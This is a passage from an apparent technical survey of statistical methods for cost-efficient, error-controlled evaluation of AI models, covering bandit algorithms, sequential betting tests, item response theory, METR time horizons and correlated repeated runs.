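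Xie, He and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices*, aim for this kind of good-enough choice. Their method, GittinsEval, treats each configuration, such as a model with a particular prompting technique and temperature, as an arm and gives it an index. The index is how high an alternative's guaranteed score would have to be for further testing of the configuration to stop being worthwhile. It is higher when the configuration looks promising, has an uncertain score or is cheap to run. GittinsEval tests the configuration with the highest index next. At any point, it recommends the configuration with the highest posterior mean minus one standard deviation, which is a cautious estimate of its score.

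In experiments on four benchmarks, GittinsEval often recommended a configuration nearly as good as the best one after spending only 1 to 2 percent of the cost of running everything. Its index is proven to maximize average performance minus cost under a statistical model, assuming the tester fully evaluates a configuration before choosing it. This result does not limit the chance of choosing a poor configuration to a stated δ.

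The threshold test that follows should start from new trials. Suppose 20 methods all have true success rates just under the 20 percent threshold, and the team runs each one 50 times. The method with the most successes will have an observed rate of about 31 percent on average, purely because the team picked the luckiest of 20. An ordinary test at the 5 percent level flags a method with 16 or more successes in 50. For a method chosen in advance, the chance of that is about 3 percent. For the luckiest of the 20, it is about 46 percent. On fresh trials, it returns to about 3 percent because luck in the first 50 trials has no effect on the next 50. (The shared bet from the previous section also avoids this bias, since the tester places each bet before seeing the result.)

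Reusing the selection data leads to false alarms about a dangerous capability. When a team is testing for usefulness, the same bias leads it to accept a prompt or model that is not good enough.

Fresh data do not protect against choosing the wrong method. If the pilot trials miss the only method that works, the fresh test will correctly show that the chosen method is below the threshold, and the team may wrongly conclude that the model is safe. In principle, the team could split the error limit, allowing 2.5 percent for naming the wrong method as best and 2.5 percent for wrongly clearing the one it named, because if the best method is below the threshold, all of them are. But this usually takes many trials. In the table above, finding the better of two methods with success rates of 10 and 8 percent takes at least 4,300 trials, while clearing both takes at least 120. A pilot contest is therefore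 useful for finding evidence that a capability is present, but it is a poor basis for concluding that the capability is absent.

### Savings measured on language models

Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, use adaptive sampling to estimate how many prompts in a benchmark have a pass rate above a set level, a problem close to the thresholding bandit. Each prompt is an arm, and each trial is one run of the system on that prompt. They start with a prior on each prompt's pass rate and update it after every run, which gives a probability q that the rate is above the level. The variance of the number of prompts above the level is the sum of q(1 − q) over all prompts.

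Suppose the level is 50 percent and the prior is uniform. A prompt that has passed all 10 trials has q = 0.9995 and adds almost nothing to the variance. A prompt that has passed 5 of 10 has q = 0.5 and adds 0.25, the maximum. The greedy version of the method runs the prompt whose next trial is expected to reduce the variance most.

On four benchmarks, Kher and colleagues compared this with spreading the runs evenly. Two of the benchmarks involved agents, with 15 household tasks from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and 27 web-search questions from GAIA. On these, the greedy version needed 43 to 44 percent fewer runs on average to estimate the count. On MT-Bench's 80 prompts, where a pass meant that a judge preferred one model's reply to another's, it needed more than 50 percent fewer. On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests where a pass was a refusal, the model treated nearly all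 the requests the same way, and the greedy version had little advantage.

The JailbreakBench result fits the theory above. Adaptive allocation saves trials by moving them from clear cases to unclear ones, so it saves little when all cases are about equally clear. A saving of 43 percent may therefore not carry over to another benchmark.

Kher and colleagues' method has no δ-correct stopping rule. Its posterior distributions remain valid however the tester chooses the prompts, but only under the assumed prior and the assumption that the prompts' pass rates are independent. The count of prompts above the level can also be accurate even when some prompts are misclassified, because one wrongly counted as above cancels out another wrongly counted as below. These individual errors matter when the tester needs a list of which harmful requests get through.

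Predicting results can save even more runs. Models that do well on the same questions tend to resemble each other, so a tester can put the known scores in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each question, and use their pattern to predict the missing ones. *Low-rank factorization* does this by describing each model and each question with a few numbers. Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano (2026) show how such predictions can mislead a search for the best model, and how to correct them, in *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization*.

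Suppose a model has answered 200 of 1,000 questions and the tester has predicted scores for the other 800. The naive estimate averages the 200 real scores and the 800 predictions, so it includes any systematic error in the predictions. For the corrected estimate, the tester draws one of the 800 questions at random, runs the model on it, and subtracts the predicted score from the real one. The tester multiplies this difference by 800 to estimate the total error in the predictions, then adds the result to the sum of real and predicted scores before dividing by 1,000. The correction is exactly right on average, however bad the predictions are, but a single draw is very noisy. Averaging many such estimates reduces the noise.

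Good predictions make the errors smaller, which makes the estimate more precise. If the predicted and true scores have a correlation of 0.6, the best weighting reduces the variance by 36 percent. When the predictions are poor, the method is designed to give them less weight.

Tolochinsky and colleagues tested this on recorded scores. They used the older half of 4,400 models to learn the patterns and searched for the best model among the newer half on two question sets, one with 12,000 questions and the other with 9,500. In the main experiments, they narrowed each search to 1,000 models and set the gap between the top two at 1, 2 or 3 points. To find the best model 95 percent of the time, the corrected method needed up to 46 percent fewer model calls than a standard bandit algorithm without predictions. Naive averaging did worse than using no predictions on both question sets and at every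 budget.

They also prove a lower limit on the probability of choosing the right model. But the theorem holds only if the variances of the corrections share a common bound and the tester sets an exploration parameter below a value that depends on the unknown gaps between the models. The 46 percent is therefore a result about these benchmarks, and a tester can't use the theorem to decide when to stop with 5 percent error.

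The correction would matter even more in a test for a new dangerous capability. A predictor trained on results from older models, none of which could do the task, would tend to predict that the new model can't do it either. Averaging in its predictions would lower the estimated success rate, making it more likely that a dangerous model is wrongly cleared.

### Comparing models with a proven error limit

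Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, account for some models costing much more to run than others. Each trial is a duel, in which two models answer the same request and a judge picks the better answer. A duel costs as much as running both models. The aim is to find the *Condorcet winner*, the model that beats every other model more than half the time. They found one in every dataset they examined, although the rest of the ranking was sometimes circular. In one dataset of image tasks, Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash.

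To name the winner, the tester has to show that each of the other models loses to something, and it need not be to the winner. Suppose model m loses to model n with win probability p_mn, and their costs are c_m and c_n. A duel between them supplies evidence of d(p_mn, ½)/(c_m + c_n) per unit of cost. If α_m is the highest such value among the models that beat m, the expected cost of any δ-correct procedure is at least

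ln(1/(4δ)) × Σ 1/α_m,

where the sum covers every model except the winner.

In the paper's three-model example, the first model beats the third 65 percent of the time and the second beats the third 60 percent of the time. If the first model costs 4 per answer and the others cost 1, each unit of evidence against the third model costs about 109 in duels with the first and 99 in duels with the second. It is therefore cheaper to eliminate the third model using only duels with the second, even though the first is the overall winner.

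Gharat and colleagues' algorithm is a version of Track-and-Stop that accounts for these costs. They prove that it names the wrong model with probability at most δ, and that its cost approaches the minimum as δ shrinks. The savings were small in simulations based on four datasets from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models. The algorithm cost 2.4 to 5.9 percent less on average than the same algorithm with costs ignored, and the 99.7 percent confidence intervals overlapped in all four datasets. Changing the stopping rule to one based on confidence intervals had a larger effect, cutting the main algorithm's cost by 4 to 48 percent.

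A duel has no threshold on success rates, so the winner may still fail most tasks. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares average scores instead, and limits the chance that a leaderboard ever includes a false claim that one model is better than another, across all pairs of models and all updates together. In the paper's test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the ranking from a single run differed from the ranking based on 20 runs in nine of 20 cases. All the differences were among three closely matched models.

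Their method runs a betting test in each direction for every pair of models and updates both tests after each complete run of the benchmark. Two models with equal overall averages may still differ on particular groups of questions, so the method bets on each group in proportion to its share of the benchmark. With other proportions, a model's strength in one group could make a bet profitable and lead to a false claim of overall advantage. A final correction for multiple comparisons requires more evidence for each claim while other comparisons remain unsettled.

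The proof assumes that complete runs are independent. Gao and colleagues warn that different random seeds do not make runs independent if they share a cache or another source of randomness. The tester must also choose the possible bet sizes and the grouping of questions before the runs begin, or from independent data, for the same reason that a threshold test should start fresh after a contest.

With ten models on GSM8K, the method settled 41 of the 45 pairs after two complete runs, using 67 percent fewer runs than the best competing method. The error limit is proven under the stated assumptions, but the reduction in runs is specific to these models and this benchmark. In principle, a tester could replace one model in a pair with a constant score of γ and use the same bets to test whether the other model's average score on the benchmark is above the threshold.

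## Choosing test items by difficulty or predicted outcome

The sorting methods in the previous section treat each task separately, so they don't use the result on one task to predict results on others. In practice, a model that can't fix a ten-minute bug will rarely complete a ten-hour project. Suppose the tester can order the tasks by difficulty so that the model's success rate never rises from one task to the next. The tester then only has to find the point where the success rate crosses the threshold. If every task gave the same result each time, a binary search could find that point among 50 tasks in at most six trials, by repeatedly trying the middle task and discarding the half that the result settles. Sorting the same tasks without an order would take 50 trials.

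### What the order saves

Real results vary, so the tester still needs repeated trials near the crossing. The minimum cost follows from asking how the answer could be wrong. For the last task above the threshold to be below it after all, only that task's rate has to be different. For an earlier task to be below, every task between it and the crossing would have to be below as well, and the trials of those tasks count against that possibility too. The same holds on the other side. If task j is the last one above the threshold, the lower bound from the previous section therefore shrinks to two terms:

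E[N] ≥ kl(δ, 1 − δ) × [1/d(p_j, γ) + 1/d(p_{j+1}, γ)].

The table compares the two bounds for a threshold of 50 percent and δ = 0.05.

| True success rates, easiest task first | Order unknown | Order known |
|---|---|---|
| 95, 90, 85, 75, 65, 35, 25, 15, 10 and 5 percent | 201 | 116 |
| Ten tasks at 60 percent, then ten at 40 percent | 2,632 | 263 |

In the first row, the two tasks next to the crossing also use the most resources, so the order saves less than half. It saves far more when many tasks lie close to the threshold.

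*Thresholding Bandit for Dose-ranging* (Garivier, Ménard and Rossi, 2017) studies a closely related problem from early drug trials. Toxicity rises with the dose, and doctors want the dose whose toxicity is closest to a target, typically 33 percent. Suppose two doses have mean toxicities of 2 and 4 on some scale, results are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the target is 6. A tester who doesn't know which dose is more toxic has to find out. A tester who already knows only has to show that the average of the two means is below 6, which takes a ninth of the samples. If the target lies between the two means, knowing the order doesn't reduce the number of samples needed.

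When the order is known, the best plan puts all the samples on the right dose and its two neighbours, however many doses there are. Garivier and colleagues warn that this result is for very small δ. They doubt that the number of doses stops mattering at ordinary error limits, because the tester must first find roughly where the right dose is.

When tasks are ordered by difficulty, the number of tasks still affects accuracy on a fixed budget, but only slightly. *The Influence of Shape Constraints on the Thresholding Bandit Problem* (Cheshire, Menard and Carpentier, 2021) measures error as the distance between the threshold and the misclassified arm (here, a task) farthest from it. With K arms and T trials, the best achievable worst-case average of this error is proportional to √(K log K / T) without an order and √(log K / T) with one. An unordered test therefore needs about K times the budget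 to reach the same accuracy, apart from constant factors. If success rates rise and then fall along the order, as they might with a setting such as sampling temperature, the error is proportional to √(K/T), so knowing this shape removes only the logarithm from the unordered formula.

### Binary search with unreliable answers

If the model happens to fail a task that it usually completes, an ordinary binary search discards the half that contains the crossing and never returns to it. Repeating each step many times fixes this, but according to Cheshire and colleagues, Karp and Kleinberg proved in 2007 that this is not the most efficient way. It is better to keep a probability for every possible location of the crossing and let later results correct earlier ones.

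With seven tasks, the crossing can fall in eight places, including before task 1 and after task 7, and the tester starts by treating all eight as equally likely. The tester also assumes that the model's success rate is at least 70 percent on every task before the crossing and at most 30 percent on every task after it. At each step, the tester runs the task that comes closest to splitting the probability in half. If the model succeeds, the tester multiplies the probability of every place after that task by 0.7 and of every place before it by 0.3. If the model fails, the tester swaps the two multipliers. In both cases, the tester then rescales the eight probabilities to add up to 1.

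In this run the true crossing comes after task 5, and the first result is misleading:

| Trial | Task | Result | Most likely place of the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | failure | before task 4 (four places, 17.5 percent each) |
| 2 | 3 | success | after task 3 (25 percent) |
| 3 | 4 | success | after task 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7 (16 percent each) |
| 4 | 5 | success | after task 5, 6 or 7 (23 percent each) |
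| 5 | 6 | failure | after task 5 (31 percent) |
| 6 | 5 | success | after task 5 (41 percent) |
| 7 | 6 | failure | after task 5 (51 percent) |

If the model kept succeeding at task 5 and failing at task 6, the probability would pass 95 percent at trial 14. A typical run has more unexpected results and takes longer.

Stopping when one place reaches 95 percent probability limits the error only on average over the eight places. To limit the error to 5 percent whichever place is the true one (a δ-correct search with δ = 0.05), the tester can wait until one place is at least 140 times as likely as every other. The ratio of a wrong place's probability to the true place's is never expected to rise from one trial to the next, so the chance that it ever reaches 140 is at most 1/140. With seven wrong places, the total chance of choosing a wrong one is at most 7/140, or 5 percent. In this run, the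 tester would stop at trial 15 under that rule.

Cheshire and colleagues report that Karp and Kleinberg's search for a 50 percent crossing uses an average number of trials proportional to (log K)/ε², where K is the number of tasks and ε is the tolerance. They also report that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor that depends on δ. Going from 50 tasks to 2,500 only doubles the number of trials, while halving the tolerance quadruples it.

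### METR's time horizon

The best-known use of ordered tasks in AI evaluation is the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit research group that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines the 50 percent horizon as how long a skilled human takes on tasks that a model completes half the time, and gives about 110 minutes for models such as OpenAI's o3. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also reports an 80 percent horizon.

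Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the estimation. METR runs each model about eight times on each task and fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s),

where t is the human time, h is the horizon and s sets how steeply success falls. At t = h the formula gives 50 percent. With an illustrative slope of s = 0.6 and a horizon of 12 hours, success reaches 80 percent only on tasks of about 1.2 hours, so the two horizons can differ by a factor of ten.

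The fit relies on few long tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, which raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had measured how long people take on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. With the larger suite, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. In February, Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's estimate for it was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR needs tasks on both sides of the crossing, and this model could already do some of the hardest tasks in the suite.

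A sequential design would concentrate on tasks near the crossing. Under the fitted curve, a trial's information about the logarithm of h is s² × p(1 − p), which is greatest when p is 50 percent. A task the model completes 99 percent of the time provides about a twenty-fifth as much, so eight runs of each easy task add little. The tester would start with a few tasks of widely spaced lengths and move towards the lengths at which the model succeeds about half the time, as in the binary search. New tasks of that length are more informative than repeated runs of the same tasks, because a single task may be unusually easy or hard for its length.

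To find out whether a model's horizon is above 16 hours, a safety team can draw tasks of about 16 hours and test whether the model completes more than half of them, without estimating the rest of the curve. With s = 0.6, a model with a 4-hour horizon would complete about 30 percent of these tasks, and a δ-correct test would need at least 33 trials on average at δ = 0.05. A model with a 12-hour horizon would complete about 46 percent, which raises the minimum average to around 715 trials. 31 long tasks are therefore too few to tell with that confidence whether a 12-hour model is above or below 16 hours. The team could add shorter tasks, but the answer would then depend on the logistic curve having the right shape.

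The estimates of how long tasks take humans are a separate source of error. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph*, a critique written for the newsletter Transformer, that they rest on a very small and biased sample of people. Binary search uses only the order of the tasks, so errors that preserve the order don't affect it. But a horizon in hours also depends on the times themselves. If the estimates for all the long tasks are twice the true times, a model whose success rate crosses 50 percent among those tasks gets a measured horizon twice its true one, and more trials won't reveal the error.

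Ordering tasks by human time may also fail when the tasks are of different kinds. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's next update, published in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and models did worse on tasks that require judgment than on coding. METR staff didn't find any of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, and models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. If a model does better on a long coding task than on a shorter judgment task, human time doesn't order those tasks by their difficulty for that model. Searching each kind of task separately would avoid the problem, but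 it would require more trials and leave even fewer tasks per search.

### Item response theory and mastery tests

Educational testing has a method for measuring difficulty without timing anyone. Item response theory estimates it from the results of earlier test-takers. In its common two-parameter form, a test-taker with ability θ answers item i correctly with probability

P_i(θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_i(θ − b_i))),

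where b_i is the item's difficulty and a_i, its *discrimination*, sets how sharply success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50 percent. METR's curve has the same form, with ln t as the difficulty, ln h as the ability and the same discrimination for every task. Multiple-choice tests often use a third parameter for the chance of guessing correctly.

An adaptive exam gives each test-taker items close to their estimated ability. In *A Procedure for Decision Making Using Tailored Testing* (1983), Mark Reckase combined this method with Wald's sequential probability ratio test for mastery testing, which determines whether ability is above a cut-off. The tester picks one ability below the cut-off and one above it. After each answer, the tester multiplies the likelihood ratio by the probability of that answer at the higher ability divided by its probability at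 the lower one, and stops when the ratio crosses one of Wald's boundaries. The items can have different success rates because each contributes its own factor.

Suppose the cut-off is 0, the two reference abilities are −0.5 and 0.5, and every item has a discrimination of 1.5. An item with difficulty 0 has success rates of 32 and 68 percent at the two abilities. A success multiplies the likelihood ratio by 2.1 and a failure divides it by the same amount, so with 5 percent error rates the test ends when the numbers of successes and failures differ by four. A model with ability 0.5 takes about ten items on average. On items with difficulty 2, the success rates are only 2.3 and 9.5 percent. A success is strong evidence of ability, but a failure is almost no evidence either way, and the same model would need about 40 items. For a threshold decision, the best items are usually those near the cut-off,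 even if the model's ability is far from it.

*Modern Sequential Analysis and Its Applications to Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Bartroff, Finkelman and Lai, 2008) replaces the likelihood ratio between two fixed abilities with a generalized likelihood ratio, which uses the ability that best fits the answers so far. It extends the optimality theory for such tests to the case where earlier answers determine the next item, and presents mastery tests that were shorter in simulations than the sequential and fixed-length tests then in use. Like Wald's result, this one assumes that the item parameters are known.

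Choosing items this way requires a calibrated item bank, which means that enough earlier test-takers have answered each item to estimate a_i and b_i. The items also have to stay secret, since an item that appears in a model's training data becomes easier for that model. The formula assumes that a single ability explains the results, and that answers to different items are independent once that ability is known. Schools can calibrate on large numbers of pupils, but AI evaluators have only earlier models. Many of these models share training data or descend from one another, so a thousand of them may provide much less information than a thousand pupils.

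The calibrated difficulties can be wrong for a new kind of model. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, the cut-off corresponds to completing half of them, and the bank lists 20 tasks with difficulties at the cut-off. A new model fails all 20, because they use a file format that its tools can't open, but completes the other 80. The mastery test starts with the 20 tasks and classifies the model as below the cut-off after four failures. The 5 percent error limit doesn't prevent this, because it relies on probabilities that are wrong for this model. Testers may notice the problem if they add some randomly chosen tasks and compare the results with the bank's predictions.

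Using several dimensions instead of one makes such surprises less likely but doesn't rule them out. In *Optimal Thresholding Linear Bandit*, Ochoa Rivera and Tewari (2024) model each arm's average as a linear function of several known features. Every trial improves the estimated weights of those features, so it gives information about all the arms. They prove a lower bound on the number of trials needed to sort arms into those above and below a threshold, within a tolerance, and give a version of Track-and-Stop that is optimal for this problem as δ shrinks. The proofs assume that the linear model is exact.

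### Predictions outside the guarantee

A tester can use predictions based on earlier models' results without assuming they are accurate. The correction in the previous section removes the predictions' errors on average when the tester draws questions with equal probability. It also works with unequal probabilities if the tester knows them, so the tester can use the predictions to set the probability of drawing each question next.

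Let a benchmark have N questions, let p̂_i be the predicted chance that the model answers question i correctly, and let q_i be the probability of choosing that question next. The tester draws a question I at random with these probabilities and records the result Z as 1 or 0. The estimate from this one trial is

Φ = (p̂_1 + … + p̂_N)/N + (Z − p̂_I)/(N q_I).

The first term is the average prediction. The second is the error in one prediction, weighted so that a question half as likely to be chosen counts twice as much. When Φ is averaged over the random choice of question, the predictions cancel, leaving the model's true average. Suppose the average prediction for 1,000 questions is 15 percent. The tester draws a question that was twice as likely to be chosen as it would be under equal probabilities. The predicted chance of a correct answer was 40 percent, and the model answers correctly. Then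 Φ = 0.15 + 0.6/2 = 0.45.

A betting test can use Φ in place of the plain result, with 1 + λ(Φ − γ) as the multiplier. This prevents the false alarm described earlier in optstop's trials, which came from testing only the unpredictable tasks. The tester may still favour those tasks, as long as every other task keeps some chance of selection and the formula accounts for that chance. Running the same bets against every possible average, instead of only γ, gives a confidence sequence.

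In the preliminary paper *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), Hsu and Shekhar work out how to choose the sampling probabilities. Their growth-oriented rule sets them so that evidence grows fastest against whichever end of the current interval is harder to exclude. A threshold test would have only γ to exclude. They pair this rule with the betting method above and with a likelihood-ratio method, which compares the predicted success rates with the closest set of rates that would give the average under test. If the predictions are exactly right, evidence in the likelihood-ratio method grows at least as fast as in any other valid method with the same sampling probabilities. Wrong predictions harm this method more than the betting method, because the errors directly reduce the evidence from each trial, whereas in the betting method they only make the results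 noisier.

The experiments tested five kinds of simulated model on 500 questions. Three kinds differed markedly from the earlier models in their average level or their pattern of right and wrong answers, and these three took longer to measure. No sampling rule was best in every case, but the betting method with uniformly random questions was competitive in all five. In a separate experiment, the betting method did much worse with growth-oriented choice than with uniform choice, even though the tester knew the true success rates.

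The reason lies in the size of the bets. A question with a very small chance of selection gives a very large correction when it does come up. To make sure that such a trial can't push the money below zero, the tester has to keep every bet small. In Hsu and Shekhar's method, a bet that the average is above m can be at most

1 / (m + 1/(N × q_min)),

where q_min is the smallest selection probability. With uniform choice, N × q_min is 1, and for m = 0.2 the largest bet is 0.83. Their growth-oriented rule guarantees each question only 5 percent of its uniform probability, which lowers the limit to about 0.05. What the tester gains by choosing better questions can be less than what the smaller bets lose. Adaptive choice also has little to offer when the questions are all about equally uncertain, since the best probabilities are then nearly uniform anyway.

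These tests used no real models, and each of the five cases had 16 runs. Hsu and Shekhar also checked only a grid of possible averages, and they note that the resulting intervals are not strictly valid in general. A threshold test avoids that problem because it needs only one bet on each side of γ.

### Savings in labels and in model runs

*CELEUS* (June 2026) never tests the same item twice. It combines the observed results with predicted scores for the remaining items, and adds a correction, like the one in Φ, for the newest item. Noise is lowest when each item's chance of being picked is proportional to the size of its prediction error. Since the tester doesn't know those errors in advance, the method favours items on which the model under test disagrees with a much smaller model. Each remaining item keeps at least 40 percent of the chance it would have under uniform sampling, compared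 with 5 percent in Hsu and Shekhar's rule, so the bets can stay larger.

The main experiments used three large sets of labelled questions and six pairs of models. In each pair, one model predicted the other's results, as when Llama-3-8B predicted those of Llama-3-70B. The table gives the median number of items needed to narrow a 95 percent interval for the error rate to a width of 5 percentage points.

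| Test set | Standard betting | New estimate, no predictions | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 |
| AG News (topics of news articles) | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 |

The full method needed 54 to 62 percent fewer items than standard betting. Between 62 and 82 percent of that saving appears in the middle column, where the tester chose items uniformly and used no predictions. The rest comes from using the small model.

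*CELEUS* also reports that a statistical guarantee can fail when it depends on predictions. An earlier method, Cer-Eval, groups similar questions and revises the groups as results come in, but its proof assumes the groups are fixed. In a simulation designed to test this problem, Cer-Eval's nominal 95 percent intervals missed the true value 16 percent of the time when the test stopped, compared with about 2 percent for those of *CELEUS*.

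The method reduces the number of labels needed, meaning the correct answers or human judgments used to score outputs. It chooses items using the tested model's outputs on the entire pool, so the tester has to run the model on every item first. That makes sense when experts grade each answer by hand, but it saves nothing on a long agent task with automatic scoring, where running the model is the main expense. Hsu and Shekhar's approach suits that case better, because its predictions come from earlier models and the new model runs only on the chosen questions.

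A small pool also makes conclusions less precise when they cover all tasks of the same kind, and not only those in the pool. For these conclusions, *CELEUS* widens the interval on each side by a margin that depends on the size of the pool, assuming that the pool's items are a random sample. The margin is 0.6 points for the 68,221 items of SST-2. For a suite of 228 tasks, the size of METR's, the same formula gives almost 10 points, so the tester would run out of tasks long before the interval narrowed to 5 points.

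Predictions from earlier models are least useful for a capability that none of them had. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and earlier models sometimes answered each of the first 500 but never answered any of the other 500. A rule that favours uncertain questions, but gives every question at least 5 percent of its probability under uniform selection, uses only about 2.5 percent of its trials on the second half. If a new model can answer those questions, there is a 28 percent chance that 50 trials include none of them. The error limit still holds, since the bets allow for what the tester hasn't seen, but the test takes much longer to detect the change. If the tester instead picks uniformly in half of the trials, at least a quarter of all trials go to questions that no earlier model could answer.

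## Dependent trials and tasks that do not represent the whole

For a betting test that clears models, the error limits in the previous sections depend on a model at or above the threshold γ having at least a γ chance of succeeding on each new trial, whatever the earlier results were. Real evaluations often break this condition, usually because of how the tester chooses and repeats tasks.

### One run on each random task

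Differences in difficulty between tasks don't by themselves make trials dependent. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives an example with two tasks. For each trial, the tester picks a task at random, with a 75 percent chance of picking the first and a 25 percent chance of picking the second. The agent completes the first task in 20 percent of its attempts and the second in 80 percent. The chance of success on a random pick is therefore 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8, or 35 percent. Earlier results don't affect which task comes up, so this chance is the same on every trial. The trials behave like tosses of a single coin, even though neither task has a success rate of 35 percent.

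The same task can also come up twice if a benchmark has 50 tasks and the tester picks one at random for every trial. Each trial's chance of success is still the benchmark's average success rate, so all the earlier methods apply, but the result applies only to those 50 tasks.

### Repeated runs on the same tasks

Suppose the tester instead runs each of the 50 tasks ten times and treats the results as 500 independent trials of everything the model might face. Runs of the same task tend to agree, so the later ones add less information than the first. The *within-task correlation* ρ (statisticians call it the intraclass correlation) measures this agreement. For success-or-failure data it is

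ρ = (variance of the tasks' success rates) / (p(1 − p)),

where p is the average success rate. It is 0 if all tasks are equally hard for the model, and 1 if the model always completes some tasks and never completes the others.

Leslie Kish worked out the cost of such clustering for surveys in 1965, and *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies his formula to language models. With m runs per task, the variance of the average score is larger than for independent trials by the *design effect*,

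1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The *effective sample size* is the number of trials divided by the design effect. With ten runs per task and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so 500 trials carry about as much information as 91 independent ones. If the model succeeds in 15 percent of the 500 trials, treating them as independent puts the result 2.8 standard errors below a threshold of 20 percent, which most people would call conclusive, but the correct figure is 1.2 standard errors.

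Doubling the number of runs to 1,000 raises the effective sample size only from 91 to 95, and more runs on these 50 tasks can never raise it above 50/ρ, or 100. Five runs on each of 100 tasks would be equivalent to 167 independent trials, and one run on each of 500 tasks would be equivalent to 500.

A sequential test can go wrong even sooner because it may stop after only a few tasks. At a threshold of 20 percent, a test using the maximum bet clears a model after 14 straight failures. If each task gets ten runs before the next one starts, those failures can come from just two tasks. Suppose the model's average success rate over all tasks is exactly 20 percent, ρ is 0.5, and the tasks' success rates follow a beta distribution (a standard family of curves for proportions). After one failure on a task, the chance that the next run of that task succeeds drops to 10 percent, and after ten failures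 it is below 2 percent. The bets on failure are then no longer fair, and the test clears this model 34 percent of the time, compared with 4.4 percent if the trials were independent.

If the tester runs all 50 tasks once before repeating any, the trials are independent until the second round begins.

### Correlations on real benchmarks

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran models 64 times on each question of two benchmarks. The correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, which tests web search and tool use, and from 0.50 to 0.74 on 50 questions from FRAMES, which tests fact-finding across several documents. On GAIA's 53 easiest questions, GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.56, so its 3,392 runs gave about as much information as 93 independent trials. The model scored 22.7 percent, and the paper's results give a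 margin of 8.7 points on either side. The margin would be 1.4 points if the runs were treated as independent, as they are in one of the paper's formulas.

These estimates of ρ are too high when there are few runs per task, because the formula counts the chance variation left in each task's average as a difference between tasks. For GPT-4o on the same questions, the estimate fell from 0.65 after two runs to 0.56 after 64.

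The correlation also varies from model to model, so a tester can't safely reuse an estimate from an earlier model. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of 69 long programming tasks, gives each model four runs per task. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 17.8 percent of runs but completed only 24.6 percent of the tasks at least once. If all tasks were equally hard, it would have completed about 54 percent of them at least once. Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in fewer runs, 10.1 percent, but completed more of the tasks at least once, 27.5 percent. If the tasks' success rates follow a beta distribution, these figures imply correlations of about 0.76 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.20 for Gemini 4 Argon. The same 276 runs are then equivalent to about 84 independent trials for the first model and 174 for the second.

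The results on individual tasks show where the correlation comes from. *Bank-World* (2026) tests agents on 25 banking tasks, with eight attempts at each. *AgentLens* (2026) repeats an evaluation of a coding agent five times on 32 combinations of scenario and simulated user.

| Evaluation and model | Attempts | Never passed | Sometimes passed | Always passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bank-World*, Sol | 8 | 5 | 12 | 8 |
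| *Bank-World*, Opus | 8 | 8 | 11 | 6 |
| *Bank-World*, Grok | 8 | 5 | 19 | 1 |
| *Bank-World*, Gemini | 8 | 6 | 19 | 0 |
| *AgentLens*, GLM-5.1 | 5 | 1 | 16 | 15 |

For Sol and Opus, more than half the tasks gave the same result in all eight attempts. Grok and Gemini were less consistent, so a tester would learn more about them by repeating a task.

Partial credit also makes the distribution of scores uneven. On the 108 computer tasks of *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), models completed 4.6 to 14.0 percent and earned partial credit on 50.0 to 67.6 percent. The rest scored zero, and the median score of the non-zero runs was 0.44. A model can therefore reach a 20 percent threshold much more easily on its average score than on the share of tasks it completes, though a betting test works for either measure.

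Results also vary between runs at temperature zero, the setting at which a model picks its words least randomly. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 113 of 980 web-development tasks changed between pass and fail across runs at this setting. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and found that a model's score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run the tester picked. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026), the standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.87 to 4.00 points on smaller sets of such problems.

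These run-to-run figures don't measure how much the score depends on which tasks are in the benchmark. A score that barely changes when the tester repeats the whole benchmark can still be several points from the model's average on other tasks of the same kind.

### Common sources, shared environments and order

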